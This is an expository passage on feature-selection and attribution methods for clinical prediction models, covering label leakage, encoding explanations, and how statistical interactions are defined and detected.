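Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed the fault in practice on images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. For every method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of a network given the whole image. With L2X, one pixel per image was enough to identify the digit 96.0% of the time. One pixel's brightness cannot distinguish ten digits, so the information had to come from the pixel's position. An independent evaluator not trained on L2X's choices was 11.4% accurate on the same pixels, about the same as guessing.

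### The feature that decides which others count

Joint training also tends to hide features that matter only because they determine which other features matter. *Have We Learned to Explain?* calls these control-flow features, after the programming term for instructions that decide which instruction runs next.

The example there is predicting the risk of death for patients with chest pain. Troponin is a blood test for heart injury. If it is abnormal, cardiac imaging helps predict the risk. If it is normal, the pain may have nothing to do with the heart, and a chest X-ray is more informative. A selector can read the troponin result and select only the appropriate image. When the predictor receives a cardiac image, it can infer that troponin was abnormal, so selecting troponin as well would increase the penalty without improving the prediction. A second lemma shows that a jointly trained selector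 at its optimum never selects such a feature.

Troponin is an effect modifier in the model because it changes how much the imaging result counts towards the predicted risk. The doctor sees the imaging result on the list but not the troponin result that made it relevant. A researcher who searched thousands of these lists for effect modifiers would miss the most important one. INVASE has the same problem with the switch feature X₁₁ in Yoon's synthetic data.

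Puli and colleagues analyse a small model with this structure, and it is easy to restate in clinical terms. Suppose troponin, the cardiac image and the chest X-ray are each abnormal in half of patients, independently. If troponin is abnormal, the outcome matches the cardiac image 90% of the time. Otherwise it matches the chest X-ray 90% of the time. A predictor that knows which image the selector chose will be right for 90% of patients. Someone who knew only that a patient's cardiac image was abnormal should expect a bad outcome with probability

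0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

because the image is irrelevant for half of the patients who have that result. The difference between 70% and 90% is information that reached the predictor through the choice of image.

### A predictor that never sees the selector's choices

The remedy in *Have We Learned to Explain?* is to train the predictor on random subsets of the features. For each training case, a fair coin flip decides whether to show or hide each feature. The flips don't depend on the patient, so the predictor can't infer the label from which features are hidden and has to learn from the values it is shown. If training succeeds, the predictor approximates p(y | x_S) for every subset S. In the troponin example, it would give a probability of 70% when shown only an abnormal cardiac image.

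EVAL-X uses this predictor to grade the selections of any method. REAL-X also uses it to train a new selector, which, like INVASE's, decides on each feature separately. The two networks have different objectives:

- Predictor: maximize E[log q(y | x_R)], where fair coin flips choose R.
- Selector: maximize E[log q(y | x_S) − λ|S|], where the selector chooses S.

The predictor never trains on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn to infer the outcome from which features were selected. Researchers can also finish training the predictor before they start training the selector, with similar results.

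Under REAL-X, a control-flow feature can be worth selecting. For a chest-pain patient whose two images disagree, adding troponin to the relevant image raises the predictor's probability for the likelier outcome from 70% to 90%. The expected log-probability rises by about 0.12, so the selector should include troponin if λ is below 0.12 and leave it out if λ is higher.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues tested REAL-X on three switching datasets much like Yoon's. Each cell below lists, in order, the percentage of cases in which the method selected the switch feature, the percentage of relevant features it found, and the false discovery rate (here, the percentage of selected features that were irrelevant).

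| Dataset | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between a product and a sum of squares | 100 / 98.4 / 10.7 | 41.1 / 80.6 / 1.3 | 24.3 / 78.5 / 22.0 |
| Switches between a product and a sum of curves | 100 / 96.7 / 6.3 | 47.2 / 80.4 / 3.1 | 31.2 / 81.1 / 20.2 |
| Switches between squares and curves | 100 / 93.5 / 2.6 | 37.6 / 86.3 / 1.1 | 61.5 / 81.0 / 19.0 |

INVASE and L2X sometimes selected the switch feature despite the lemma. *Have We Learned to Explain?* attributes this to incomplete training in INVASE and to a k large enough to leave room for the feature in L2X. REAL-X always selected the switch feature but had a higher false discovery rate than INVASE on all three datasets, which the paper attributes to its predictor having to work from random selections. This seems a good trade for a clinical explanation, because an irrelevant extra feature wastes some of the doctor's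 attention, while a missing effect modifier leaves the doctor with a wrong account of the prediction.

On the first dataset, INVASE looked better than REAL-X when each method was evaluated with its own predictor, with an AUROC of 0.803 against 0.782. When both were evaluated with EVAL-X, REAL-X scored higher, with 0.774 against 0.740 for INVASE.

### Digits, chest X-rays and two radiologists

The differences were much larger on images. The X-ray test used 5,600 images from a public collection. About half showed cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), and the rest were normal. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues built BASE-X as a control. It trains its two networks jointly but is otherwise the same as REAL-X, so any difference between their results comes from the joint training.

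| Method | Digits: accuracy of own predictor | Digits: accuracy under EVAL-X | X-rays: accuracy of own predictor | X-rays: accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 97.8% | – | 78.0% | – |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

A method can score low under EVAL-X without encoding its prediction in the selection. On the digits, INVASE selected much the same pixels for every image, which looks more like poor training. BASE-X did seem to encode its predictions, because it marked 1s and 7s by selecting very few pixels or none.

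The X-ray test set had only 300 images, so each accuracy has a margin of error of five or six percentage points. Under EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods were therefore indistinguishable from chance, while REAL-X was clearly better. But REAL-X had an advantage because it trains its selector against the same kind of network that EVAL-X uses for grading.

Two radiologists provided a check that did not depend on any network. Doctors diagnose cardiomegaly by comparing the widest diameter of the heart with that of the chest, so a useful selection should show the edges of both. For each of 50 X-rays, the radiologists saw the four methods' selections in random order and ranked them by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, so it almost always came first. BASE-X averaged 2.29, INVASE 2.85 and L2X 3.57.

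The ranking is good evidence that REAL-X's selections were more useful to a radiologist than the others, but weaker evidence about what the network relied on. If a network had recognized sick patients from a mark left by a particular scanner, a selection that correctly showed the mark would have ranked last.

REAL-X also depends on how well its single predictor handles every subset of features. Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability as statistical inference*, note that when a constant such as zero replaces the hidden features, the ideal predictor has sudden jumps that neural networks fit badly. They propose multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times with plausible values and averages the predictions. Hide&Seek's random replacements are a similar but simpler idea.

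To test it, they placed a handwritten digit next to a picture of a garment and used only the digit as the label. Selecting any garment pixel was therefore a mistake, and a sign that the predictor was drawing information from the pattern of selection. When the methods selected about 10% of the pixels, they chose fewer from the garment with multiple imputation than with the constant replacements used by L2X, INVASE and REAL-X.

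### Explanations that argue for one outcome

SHAP and LIME have no jointly trained selector, but they can leak an answer in another way. Both explain the score of one chosen outcome, such as "will be readmitted", and give low scores to features that count against it. A reader who sees only the highest-scoring features misses the opposing evidence. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, call these methods class-dependent. They imagine a discharge note recording that a patient "denies chest pain". The full note might support a 55% chance of readmission, but without the low-scoring word "denies" the patient might appear to have an 80% chance.

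If a method explains the outcome that actually occurred, its top features can provably predict that outcome better than the full record does. The extra accuracy can only come from the outcome itself, a problem called label leakage. A method that doesn't use the true outcome cannot beat the full record on average. But if it explains the outcome with the highest predicted probability, it can still make that outcome look more certain than it is for some patients.

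Their test gives an EVAL-X-style evaluator a growing share of each record, starting with the top-scoring features, and plots how well it predicts. A curve that rises above the result for the full record suggests leakage. Many class-dependent methods produced such curves when explaining the true outcome on electrocardiograms, retinal photographs and hospital discharge notes. Any hospital with recorded outcomes could run this test. But a curve may also rise because of estimation error, if the evaluator works better with fewer features. To gauge that error, Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath also plotted curves for SHAP-KL, a version of SHAP that scores each feature by how much it helps to reproduce the full predicted distribution. SHAP-KL cannot leak on average, so any rise above the full-record result must be estimation error. Its curves rose less than those of the class-dependent methods, which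 suggests that leakage was the main cause of their rises.

The case against the standard methods is weaker in clinical use, where nobody knows the true outcome yet. When the methods explained the predicted outcome instead, LIME and one version of SHAP scored best on the discharge notes, while REAL-X failed to train on the notes. REAL-X scored best on the electrocardiograms but was among the worst on the retinal photographs. For a model with two outcomes, a simple precaution is to display the strongest positive and negative scores, because SHAP's scores for one outcome are the negatives of its scores for the other.

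### What would a selection without leakage look like?

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, set the strictest standard. Let S be the selected features. A selector has no label leakage if

p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S)

and no feature leakage if

p(x_rest | x_S) = p(x_rest | x_S, the selector chose S)

Knowing that the selector chose a set of features S should not change anyone's beliefs about the outcome or about the features left out. Both conditions provably hold exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values of the features in S.

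A quick way to check a selector for leaks is to change a feature it left out for one patient and run it again. If the probability of the original selection changes, the selector leaks. In the chest-pain example, changing troponin from abnormal to normal would make the selector choose the X-ray instead of the cardiac image. But almost any network that reads the full record will fail this check, and failing does not show how misleading the selections are.

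Oosterhuis and colleagues measured the effect on an artificial problem with ten yes-or-no features, where they knew the probability of every record and could calculate the best performance possible without leakage. L2X, INVASE and TabNet, a network with built-in feature selection, all exceeded that limit, as did even REAL-X, which was designed to prevent encoding. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the outcome depended on all ten. Nobody could repeat this calculation on hospital records, because it requires knowing the complete distribution of the data.

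Their own method, SUWR, reveals features one step at a time. It begins without information about the patient, so its first choice follows the same rule for everyone. After reading that feature's value, it either stops or chooses another, and it cannot undo a choice. For chest pain, it could check everyone's troponin first and then choose the image. On the dataset that switches between a product and a sum of squares, SUWR always selected the switch feature. Its AUROC was 0.810, compared with 0.792 for INVASE and 0.748 for REAL-X. About 20% of the features SUWR selected were irrelevant, compared with 41.9% for REAL-X. REAL-X's false discovery rate was about four times what its designers had reported for nearly the same data, so the setup must matter a great deal.

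The strict standard can rule out reasonable selections. Suppose a patient's only abnormal result is a very low sodium level. A selector without leakage cannot skip the other 30 features and select only sodium, because skipping them would reveal that they were unremarkable. But a doctor who mentions only the sodium reveals the same thing, and colleagues don't find that misleading.

It may therefore be more useful to measure leakage than to forbid it, and the definition by Puli and colleagues allows that. They call an explanation encoding if, for some selections, the outcome still depends on whether the selector chose S once the values in S are known. This is close to label leakage, but it tolerates a selector that responds to unselected features if they add nothing about the outcome. The strength of the dependence is a mutual information, which is zero only for explanations that do not encode.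 Their score, STRIPE-X, combines it with EVAL-X:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × (information about the outcome in the choice of features)

The chest-pain example shows why EVAL-X alone is not enough. It scores an explanation by the average log-probability of the true outcome, so higher is better. The misleading explanation, which selects the relevant image and hides troponin, scores −0.44. Always selecting the cardiac image hides nothing but scores only −0.61, because that image is irrelevant for half of the patients. The choice of image in the misleading explanation carries about 0.10 units of information, so with α = 20, the value Puli and colleagues used, its score drops to about −2.5 while the other stays at −0.61.

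Puli and colleagues prove that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes, but a limit on the number of features can make that score unattainable. When they restricted REAL-X to one feature in simulated data, it left out the switch feature in at least 80% of cases. On composite pictures in which a coloured patch determined which of two animals set the label, it left out the patch every time. A doctor who insists on very short lists could therefore cause REAL-X to encode, which it was designed to prevent.

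STRIPE-X can be run on real data, since it needs only the EVAL-X predictor and a second network that estimates how likely the selector was to choose a given subset. But with α = 20, an error of 0.01 in the estimated information shifts the score by 0.2, more than the gap between the two EVAL-X scores in the example, so STRIPE-X is better suited to detecting severe encoding than to ranking two reasonable methods.

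A selection that encodes the prediction can mislead people who don't know the code. Puli and colleagues describe film reviews that mention both a bad day and a film. A selector that has classified a review as negative can pick the word "terrible", even though it describes the day. People would infer from that word that the review is negative, as a network would. So the agreement between the network and human readers who saw L2X's ten words doesn't rule out this kind of encoding.

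### When attribution methods disagree

A doctor who asks for a second explanation of the same prediction may get a different answer. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks, in which the median rank correlation between methods was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. They argue that disagreement is informative only if the methods were computing the same quantity. LIME and the Shapley calculation compute different quantities, so they could give the bleeding patient's kidney impairment different scores and both be correct.

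Clinical studies report widely varying agreement between explanation methods. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* compared SHAP and LIME across five kinds of model. The two methods shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average overlap was 4.0 for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 2.5 for logistic regression. Two random lists of five from a dozen features would share about two, so 2.5 is not much agreement. Part of the variation comes from the choice of patient. The study attributes one low overlap, two of five for cirrhosis, to the unusual region of the data around the representative case that LIME was used to explain.

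In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, the highest rank correlation between any two of SHAP, LIME and permutation importance was 0.11. Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy falls across all patients when one feature's values are shuffled, so it was unlikely to match SHAP or LIME, which explain single predictions. The study is right that publishing only one of the three gives clinicians a partial picture, but the low correlation doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

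In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, SHAP and LIME agreed on the top three features: the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, diabetes and age. The study concludes that these are indisputably the core predictors. A more cautious reading is that the model depends heavily on them, since both methods explain the same model and will reproduce its mistakes.

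Disagreement is more worrying when the method stays the same. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, replaced exact ages with age bands and recalculated the explanations. Depending on the test, 45% to 94% of cases had a large change in SHAP attribution although the predicted class stayed the same. The ranking of features hardly changed, so it was much more reliable than the attribution values in this experiment. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP when Patel repeated the calculation, because it depends on random samples. A hospital can measure this noise by running the explanation several times.

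Repetition doesn't help when correlated features can substitute for each other. If two kidney tests carry almost the same information, one trained model may rely on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated in this way, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models and complete at once. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable attributions. The paper advises comparing explanations across many equally good models. If two features keep switching order in the rankings, a doctor has no reason to treat one as more important for the patient.

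Even when a ranking of features is perfectly stable, taking the top few may not give the best short list at every length. *Don't be fooled* gives an example with three features. The first two predict the outcome perfectly together but poorly on their own, while the third is almost perfect by itself. The best single feature is therefore the third, and the best pair is the first two. No ranking can produce both lists, because its top two features must include its top feature.

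## What is a statistical interaction, and why does a feature list not show it?

Two features have a statistical interaction when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Features that predict an outcome well together but poorly apart often interact. A feature list can name both features without showing that they interact. Even exact scores for a patient can be the same under a model that contains an interaction and a model that doesn't.

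### Effects that do not add up

In the bleeding model, log-odds = −3 + 0.5K + 0.5D + 2KD + S, the drug adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a patient with healthy kidneys and 2.5 to the log-odds of a patient with kidney impairment. If the effects were additive, the drug would add the same amount for both. For non-smokers, the departure from additivity is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = 0 + 2.5 + 2.5 − 3 = 2

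where the numbers in brackets are the values of K and D.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*, give a definition that covers any number of features. The features in a set I interact in f if and only if no choice of functions fᵢ satisfies

f(x) = Σ over i ∈ I of fᵢ(x without xᵢ)

Each fᵢ can be any function that doesn't depend on feature i. Kidney impairment and smoking don't interact in the bleeding model, because the smoking term doesn't depend on kidney impairment and the rest of the formula doesn't depend on smoking. Kidney impairment and the drug do interact, because the calculation above gives 2, and it would give 0 for any sum of a function that doesn't depend on K and a function that doesn't depend on D.

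The definition concerns how features combine, and each feature's own effect can have any shape. A model whose log-odds rise with the square of age and fall with the logarithm of weight is nonlinear, but it has no interaction on the log-odds scale.

Interactions can involve more than two features. In the function x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), an example from Tsang and colleagues, the first term is a pairwise interaction and the second is a three-way interaction. A three-way interaction in the bleeding model would mean that smoking changes how strongly the drug and the kidneys interact. Adding a term KDS would make the departure from additivity 2 for non-smokers and 3 for smokers. Three features can interact only if every pair among them does too, and the same is true of larger sets. The number of candidate interactions still grows fast as more features are allowed in each. The 31 features in Yoon's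 heart failure data form 465 pairs and 4,495 triples.

### From field trials to the functional ANOVA

Statisticians have studied interactions since at least 1925, when Ronald Fisher published his work on the analysis of variance (ANOVA), which built on decades of crop data from the Rothamsted research station in England. ANOVA divides the variation in a result, such as crop yield, into parts due to each factor and parts due to their combinations. Enouen and Liu credit John Tukey with identifying non-additivity in 1949 as the key property of an interaction. Experiments were expensive, so researchers often ignored interactions among three or more factors or assumed they were zero.

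The functional ANOVA applies the same idea to a function:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼₖ(xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) + …

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, each fᵢⱼ is the joint effect of a pair, and the sum continues up to a term that contains all d features.

This equation alone doesn't fix the terms. The bleeding formula can also take the form

log-odds = −3 + 2.5K + 2.5D − 2(K or D) + S

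where "K or D" is 1 if the patient has kidney impairment, takes the drug, or both. Both formulas predict the same risk for every patient. But a reader of the original would report small main effects and a positive interaction, while a reader of the new one would report large main effects and a negative interaction. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, call such readings contradictory and show that AND and OR contain the same pure interaction apart from its sign. In both cases, it is a weighted form of XOR ("exclusive or"), which depends only on whether the two features differ.

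They solve this by counting as an interaction only what no function of fewer features can explain. In practice, each joint term must average zero over patients who share the values of all but one of its features. For a pair of features, they lay out the joint effects as a table, subtract the average of each row and column, and add those averages to the main effects, so the model's predictions don't change. They repeat this until every row and column average is zero.

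If the features are independent, the terms have simple formulas, which *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning* (2025) gives for an outcome with mean zero. For a model with any mean, they become

f₀ = E[f(X)]

fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ] − f₀

fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f(X) | Xᵢ = xᵢ, Xⱼ = xⱼ] − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ) − f₀

Take again a population in which a fifth of patients have kidney impairment, half take the drug and a quarter smoke, all independently. The bleeding model becomes

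log-odds = −2.2 + 1.5(K − 0.2) + 0.9(D − 0.5) + (S − 0.25) + 2(K − 0.2)(D − 0.5)

The main effect of kidney impairment is now 1.5 instead of 0.5, because half of these patients take the drug, so the joint term adds 1 on average. If nobody took the drug, the main effect would be 0.5. The size of a main effect depends on the population, even when the formula is fixed.

A pairwise term can be zero even when the two features interact. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. By the formal definition, all three pairs interact. But the joint effect of any pair reverses when the third feature changes sign, so it averages to zero, and an analysis limited to pairwise terms would miss these interactions.

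### Two models with the same scores

For a non-smoker with kidney impairment who takes the drug, the bleeding model gives log-odds of −3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 = 0, which is a risk of 50%. With all features at zero as the reference, the Shapley values are 1.5 for kidney impairment, 1.5 for the drug and 0 for smoking.

Now consider a model without an interaction:

log-odds = −3 + 1.5K + 1.5D + S

It predicts the same 50% for this patient, and the Shapley values are again 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The two models give different predictions for patients with only one of the two risk factors.

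| Non-smoker with | Model with the interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither risk factor | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Kidney impairment only | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| The drug only | 7.6% | 18.2% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

When the drug is removed from the patient's record, the model with the interaction predicts 7.6% and the additive model predicts 18.2%. A doctor who had only the scores could not tell which prediction to expect. Subtracting the drug's score of 1.5 from the log-odds gives the right answer for the additive model but understates the change for the other model, because removing the drug also removes the joint term.

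The scores are the same because a Shapley value divides every joint effect equally among the features involved, as Enouen and Liu show by rewriting the formula. Each score of 1.5 therefore includes half of the joint term in the model with the interaction, but is entirely main effect in the additive model. The same division explains the scores in the population example, where a smoker with both risk factors had scores of 1.6 for kidney impairment and 0.85 for the drug. That patient's joint term is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and each score includes 0.4 of it.

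Scores from many patients can reveal an interaction that a doctor, who sees only one patient's scores, would miss. With this reference, kidney impairment always scores 1.5 in the additive model. In the model with the interaction, it scores 1.5 for patients who take the drug and 0.5 for those who don't. A researcher who saw the score vary among patients with the same kidney status would know that another feature interacts with kidney impairment, and could look for it by sorting the patients by their other features.

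### Selecting both features is not reporting an interaction

Selection methods can be sensitive to interactions. On the XOR data, L2X found both features, even though neither predicts the label by itself. But its output was only a list of the two features, which doesn't show that they interact.

In Yoon's tests, INVASE selected exactly the right features for both the product of two features and the sum of four squares. Only the product is an interaction in the log-odds, but the lists don't show this. For both bleeding models, even a perfect selector would list all three features for every patient, because all three always affect the risk.

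A feature can also become useful only alongside another without the two interacting. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, imagine an exam in which doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two, whatever else a student does. Most students who did the homework skip the session, so the average score is 3 both for students who attended and for those who did not. Attendance alone doesn't help predict the score, but attendance and homework together predict it exactly. A treatment could look just as uninformative in hospital records if doctors gave it mostly to the sickest patients and its benefit cancelled their extra risk.

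### An interaction on one scale can vanish on another

The additive bleeding model has no interaction on the log-odds scale, but it does have one on the risk scale. Adding 1.5 to the log-odds raises the risk from 4.7% to 18.2%, and adding another 1.5 raises it to 50%. The second risk factor therefore adds 31.8 percentage points for a patient who already has the first, but only 13.5 points for a patient without it.

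On the risk-ratio scale, the measure of interaction is the risk ratio for both factors together divided by the product of their separate risk ratios, so a value of 1 means no interaction.

| Scale | No interaction would be | Model with the interaction | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Risk | 0 points | 39.6 points | 18.3 points |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 4.1 | 0.71 |

So the additive model has no interaction on one scale, a positive one on another and a negative one on a third. The model is still additive, because "additive" describes how it combines its terms before converting the total to a risk.

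The same thing can happen in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) describes a study in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% for non-smokers exposed to asbestos, 0.95% for smokers not exposed to asbestos, and 4.5% for smokers exposed to asbestos. The combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by about 3 percentage points, but the combined risk ratio is 0.78 times the product of the separate ratios. Asbestos therefore adds far more percentage points of risk for smokers than for non-smokers, even though it multiplies smokers' risk by a smaller factor.

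If two exposures both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. VanderWeele and Knol point out that reporting that an interaction exists on some scale is therefore relatively uninteresting, since it means only that both exposures have some effect.

### Which scale suits which decision?

Epidemiologists have long debated whether to measure interaction by adding risks or by multiplying them. The strongest case for adding comes from deciding who should get a treatment. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people without a certain genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with it. The risk ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no multiplicative interaction. But 100 doses would cure three extra people without the genotype and six with it. If the drug raised the chance to only 9% in people with the genotype, the risk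 ratio would be higher in people without it, but treating people with it would still produce more extra cures.

A constant risk ratio can also lead a doctor to conclude wrongly that a mutation doesn't matter for prescribing. The factor V Leiden mutation raises the baseline risk of venous thrombosis, a blood clot in a vein, about sevenfold. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk by roughly the same factor in women with and without the mutation. Because women with the mutation start at a higher risk, the same multiplication adds many more clots among them than among the same number of women without it.

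For such reasons, the 2007 STROBE guideline for reporting observational studies described a consensus that the additive scale is more appropriate for public health and clinical decisions (Thompson and Zhao, 2020, *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction*). Yet VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which 61% assessed interaction or effect modification and only one reported an additive measure. They suggest the main reason is convenience, because standard logistic regression software reports the multiplicative measure automatically.

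The multiplicative scale makes more sense for some questions about mechanism. *Annual Research Review*, an article on neurodevelopmental disorders, considers early risk factors that make some children vulnerable and later factors that act only on those children. If a child must pass through both stages to develop the disorder, the risk is the probability of the first times the probability of the second. The effects of factors that act on different stages then multiply, and a departure from multiplication needs explaining. VanderWeele and Knol instead associate the additive scale with mechanism, because additive interaction can sometimes show that some people would become ill only if exposed to both factors. The two positions concern different mechanisms, so a researcher has to specify the hypothesis before choosing the scale.

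Differences in risk are the natural measure for a doctor deciding which patients would benefit most from a treatment, provided those differences reflect causal effects. A researcher checking what a risk model has computed will often find log-odds simpler, because a model that adds its terms on the log-odds scale can appear to have many interactions once its output is converted to risks. Anyone who can run the model can calculate both measures.

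Researchers who have only odds ratios, as in many case–control studies, can still find the direction of an additive interaction if the outcome is rare. They calculate the relative excess risk due to interaction:

RERI = OR(both) − OR(first only) − OR(second only) + 1

VanderWeele and Knol apply this to a breast cancer study with odds ratios of 1.12 for alcohol, 1.21 for a genetic variant and 2.09 for both. The result is 0.76, which is positive and so means a positive additive interaction. The size of this number is harder to interpret than its sign because it depends on the baseline risk.

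### Why correlated features blur interactions

Estimating an interaction requires patients with every combination of the two features. If doctors avoid the drug in patients with kidney impairment, the records may contain only a handful of patients who had the impairment and took the drug. The estimate of the joint term then depends on those few patients' outcomes.

More data would not remove a second difficulty, which is that correlation changes how much of a joint term is an interaction at all. If two features were always equal, their product x₁x₂ would be the same as x₁², a curve in one feature. When features are partly correlated, curves in each feature can reproduce part of the product. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) works out an example with correlations of 0.2. The pure interaction in X₁X₂ becomes

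X₁X₂ − (5/26)(X₁² + X₂²) + 12/65

and the squares move into the main effects. With uncorrelated inputs, the whole product counts as interaction. *The SKIM-FA Kernel* (2021) shows that the gap between the two decompositions widens as the correlation grows.

A model can also contain an interaction where the population has only a curved main effect. For example, if a patient's risk rises with the square of one kidney test, a model may fit the data almost as well by using the product of two correlated kidney tests instead.

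Predictive power alone doesn't show whether features interact. König and colleagues compare two versions of Y = X₁ + X₂ + cX₁X₂ with normally distributed features. In one, c is 0 and the features are uncorrelated. In the other, c is √6 and the correlation is 0.5. In both versions, either feature alone explains half of the variance in Y, and the two together explain all of it. A researcher who knew how well every subset of features predicts Y could not tell the versions apart, because in the correlated version the interaction adds as much to the pair's joint predictive power as the overlap between the features takes away. König and colleagues therefore fit the best additive model and count the variance it leaves unexplained as interaction, which is 26% in the correlated version and zero in the other.

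For clinical data, the choice of distribution can change the risk curves a doctor sees. Lengerich and colleagues trained models to predict death in hospital among intensive-care patients, then separated main effects from interactions under several assumed distributions of the features. Although the predictions stayed identical, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test involved in many interactions, changed enough near a value of 50 to support different interpretations.

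All terms of the functional ANOVA are uncorrelated when the features are independent, but with dependent features, two terms are guaranteed to be uncorrelated only if one term's features are all among the other's, as with a pair's joint effect and either of its main effects. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit way to calculate the terms for dependent continuous features. The method assumes that the features lie within fixed limits and that no combination within those limits is vanishingly rare. Hospital records often break the second assumption because some combinations, such as a diastolic blood pressure above the systolic one, should never occur.

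### In the model or in the population?

The definition of interaction applies to any function, so it matters whether a claim is about the model, f, or the population function E[y | x], the true average outcome for patients with record x, which a trained model only approximates. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) observes that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none, because it also fits noise.

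An interaction can reappear every time someone retrains the model and still involve the wrong pair of features. Gao and Sun count it as real for the model even if the process that generated the data has the interaction between a different, correlated pair. In the bleeding example, anaemia often accompanies kidney impairment, so a model could learn that the drug is especially dangerous for anaemic patients rather than for those with kidney impairment. Its predictions might be nearly as good as those of the correct formula, and a model retrained on new samples from the same hospital would probably learn the same interaction.

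Even an interaction in the population need not be causal. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* separates two causal questions that researchers often confuse. The first is how two exposures, such as smoking and asbestos, jointly affect an outcome. The second is whether the effect of one exposure differs between groups, such as older and younger patients, which involves no claim about the effect of changing someone's group. A doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs to answer only the second. If the model has learned an interaction with anaemia instead of kidney impairment, a warning based on it would needlessly cover anaemic patients with healthy kidneys and miss patients who have kidney impairment without anaemia.

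## How are interactions read out of a trained model?

Before researchers can check an interaction against patients' outcomes, they have to find it in the model. A neural network, unlike the bleeding formula, has no product term to look for. Some methods use the model's predictions, others compare the model with a second one that cannot use the interaction, and one examines the weights inside the network. Most describe the model as a whole, but a few report the interactions behind one patient's prediction, which makes them similar to feature attribution.

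### Friedman's H-squared

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, start from partial dependence, the model's average output as chosen features vary. To find the partial dependence on kidney impairment and the drug together, a researcher sets both to given values in every patient's record, runs the model on the altered records and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a surface, F_jk. Varying one feature at a time gives two curves, F_j and F_k. After shifting all three to average zero, the researcher calculates

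H²_jk = Σᵢ [F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − F_j(xᵢⱼ) − F_k(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ F_jk(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

where i runs over the patients. Without an interaction, the surface is the sum of the two curves and H² is zero. Otherwise, H² is the share of the surface's variation that the curves leave unexplained. Suppose again that a fifth of patients have kidney impairment and half take the drug, independently. The surface for the bleeding model then has a variance of 0.72, of which the interaction contributes 0.16, so H² is 0.22.

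Friedman and Popescu define similar statistics for three features and for one feature against all the others. A researcher can therefore first find the features that interact with any other, then identify which features they interact with, then check for three-way interactions. They tested this on 5,000 artificial cases with 100 features, only eight of which affected the outcome. After subtracting the values expected by chance, they correctly identified one three-way interaction and one two-way interaction, and found no interactions among the three features with purely additive effects.

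H² can be large even when a pair of features has almost no effect on the prediction. The pair's surface is then nearly flat, so a little noise can account for most of its variation. This may explain a result in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018), where the statistic missed the only true interaction in a simulated dataset and was highest for two pairs of irrelevant features. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variation of the whole model when only influential interactions are of interest. For the bleeding model, that gives 0.18.

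The calculation also uses predictions for patients who may not exist. To draw the curve for kidney impairment, a researcher has to set impairment to 1 in every record, including those of patients who take the drug, even if no real patient had both. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) show that this can inflate the estimated interaction. Their example is the function x₁³ + x₂³, which has no interaction. When they removed all the cases in which both features were positive and trained a new model, the estimate rose from 0.024 to 0.082.

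Computing one surface for 1,000 patients takes a million predictions if every patient has a different pair of values. Using fewer patients saves time but, according to *Model Transparency and Interpretability* (2022), makes the statistic unstable.

### Additive Groves

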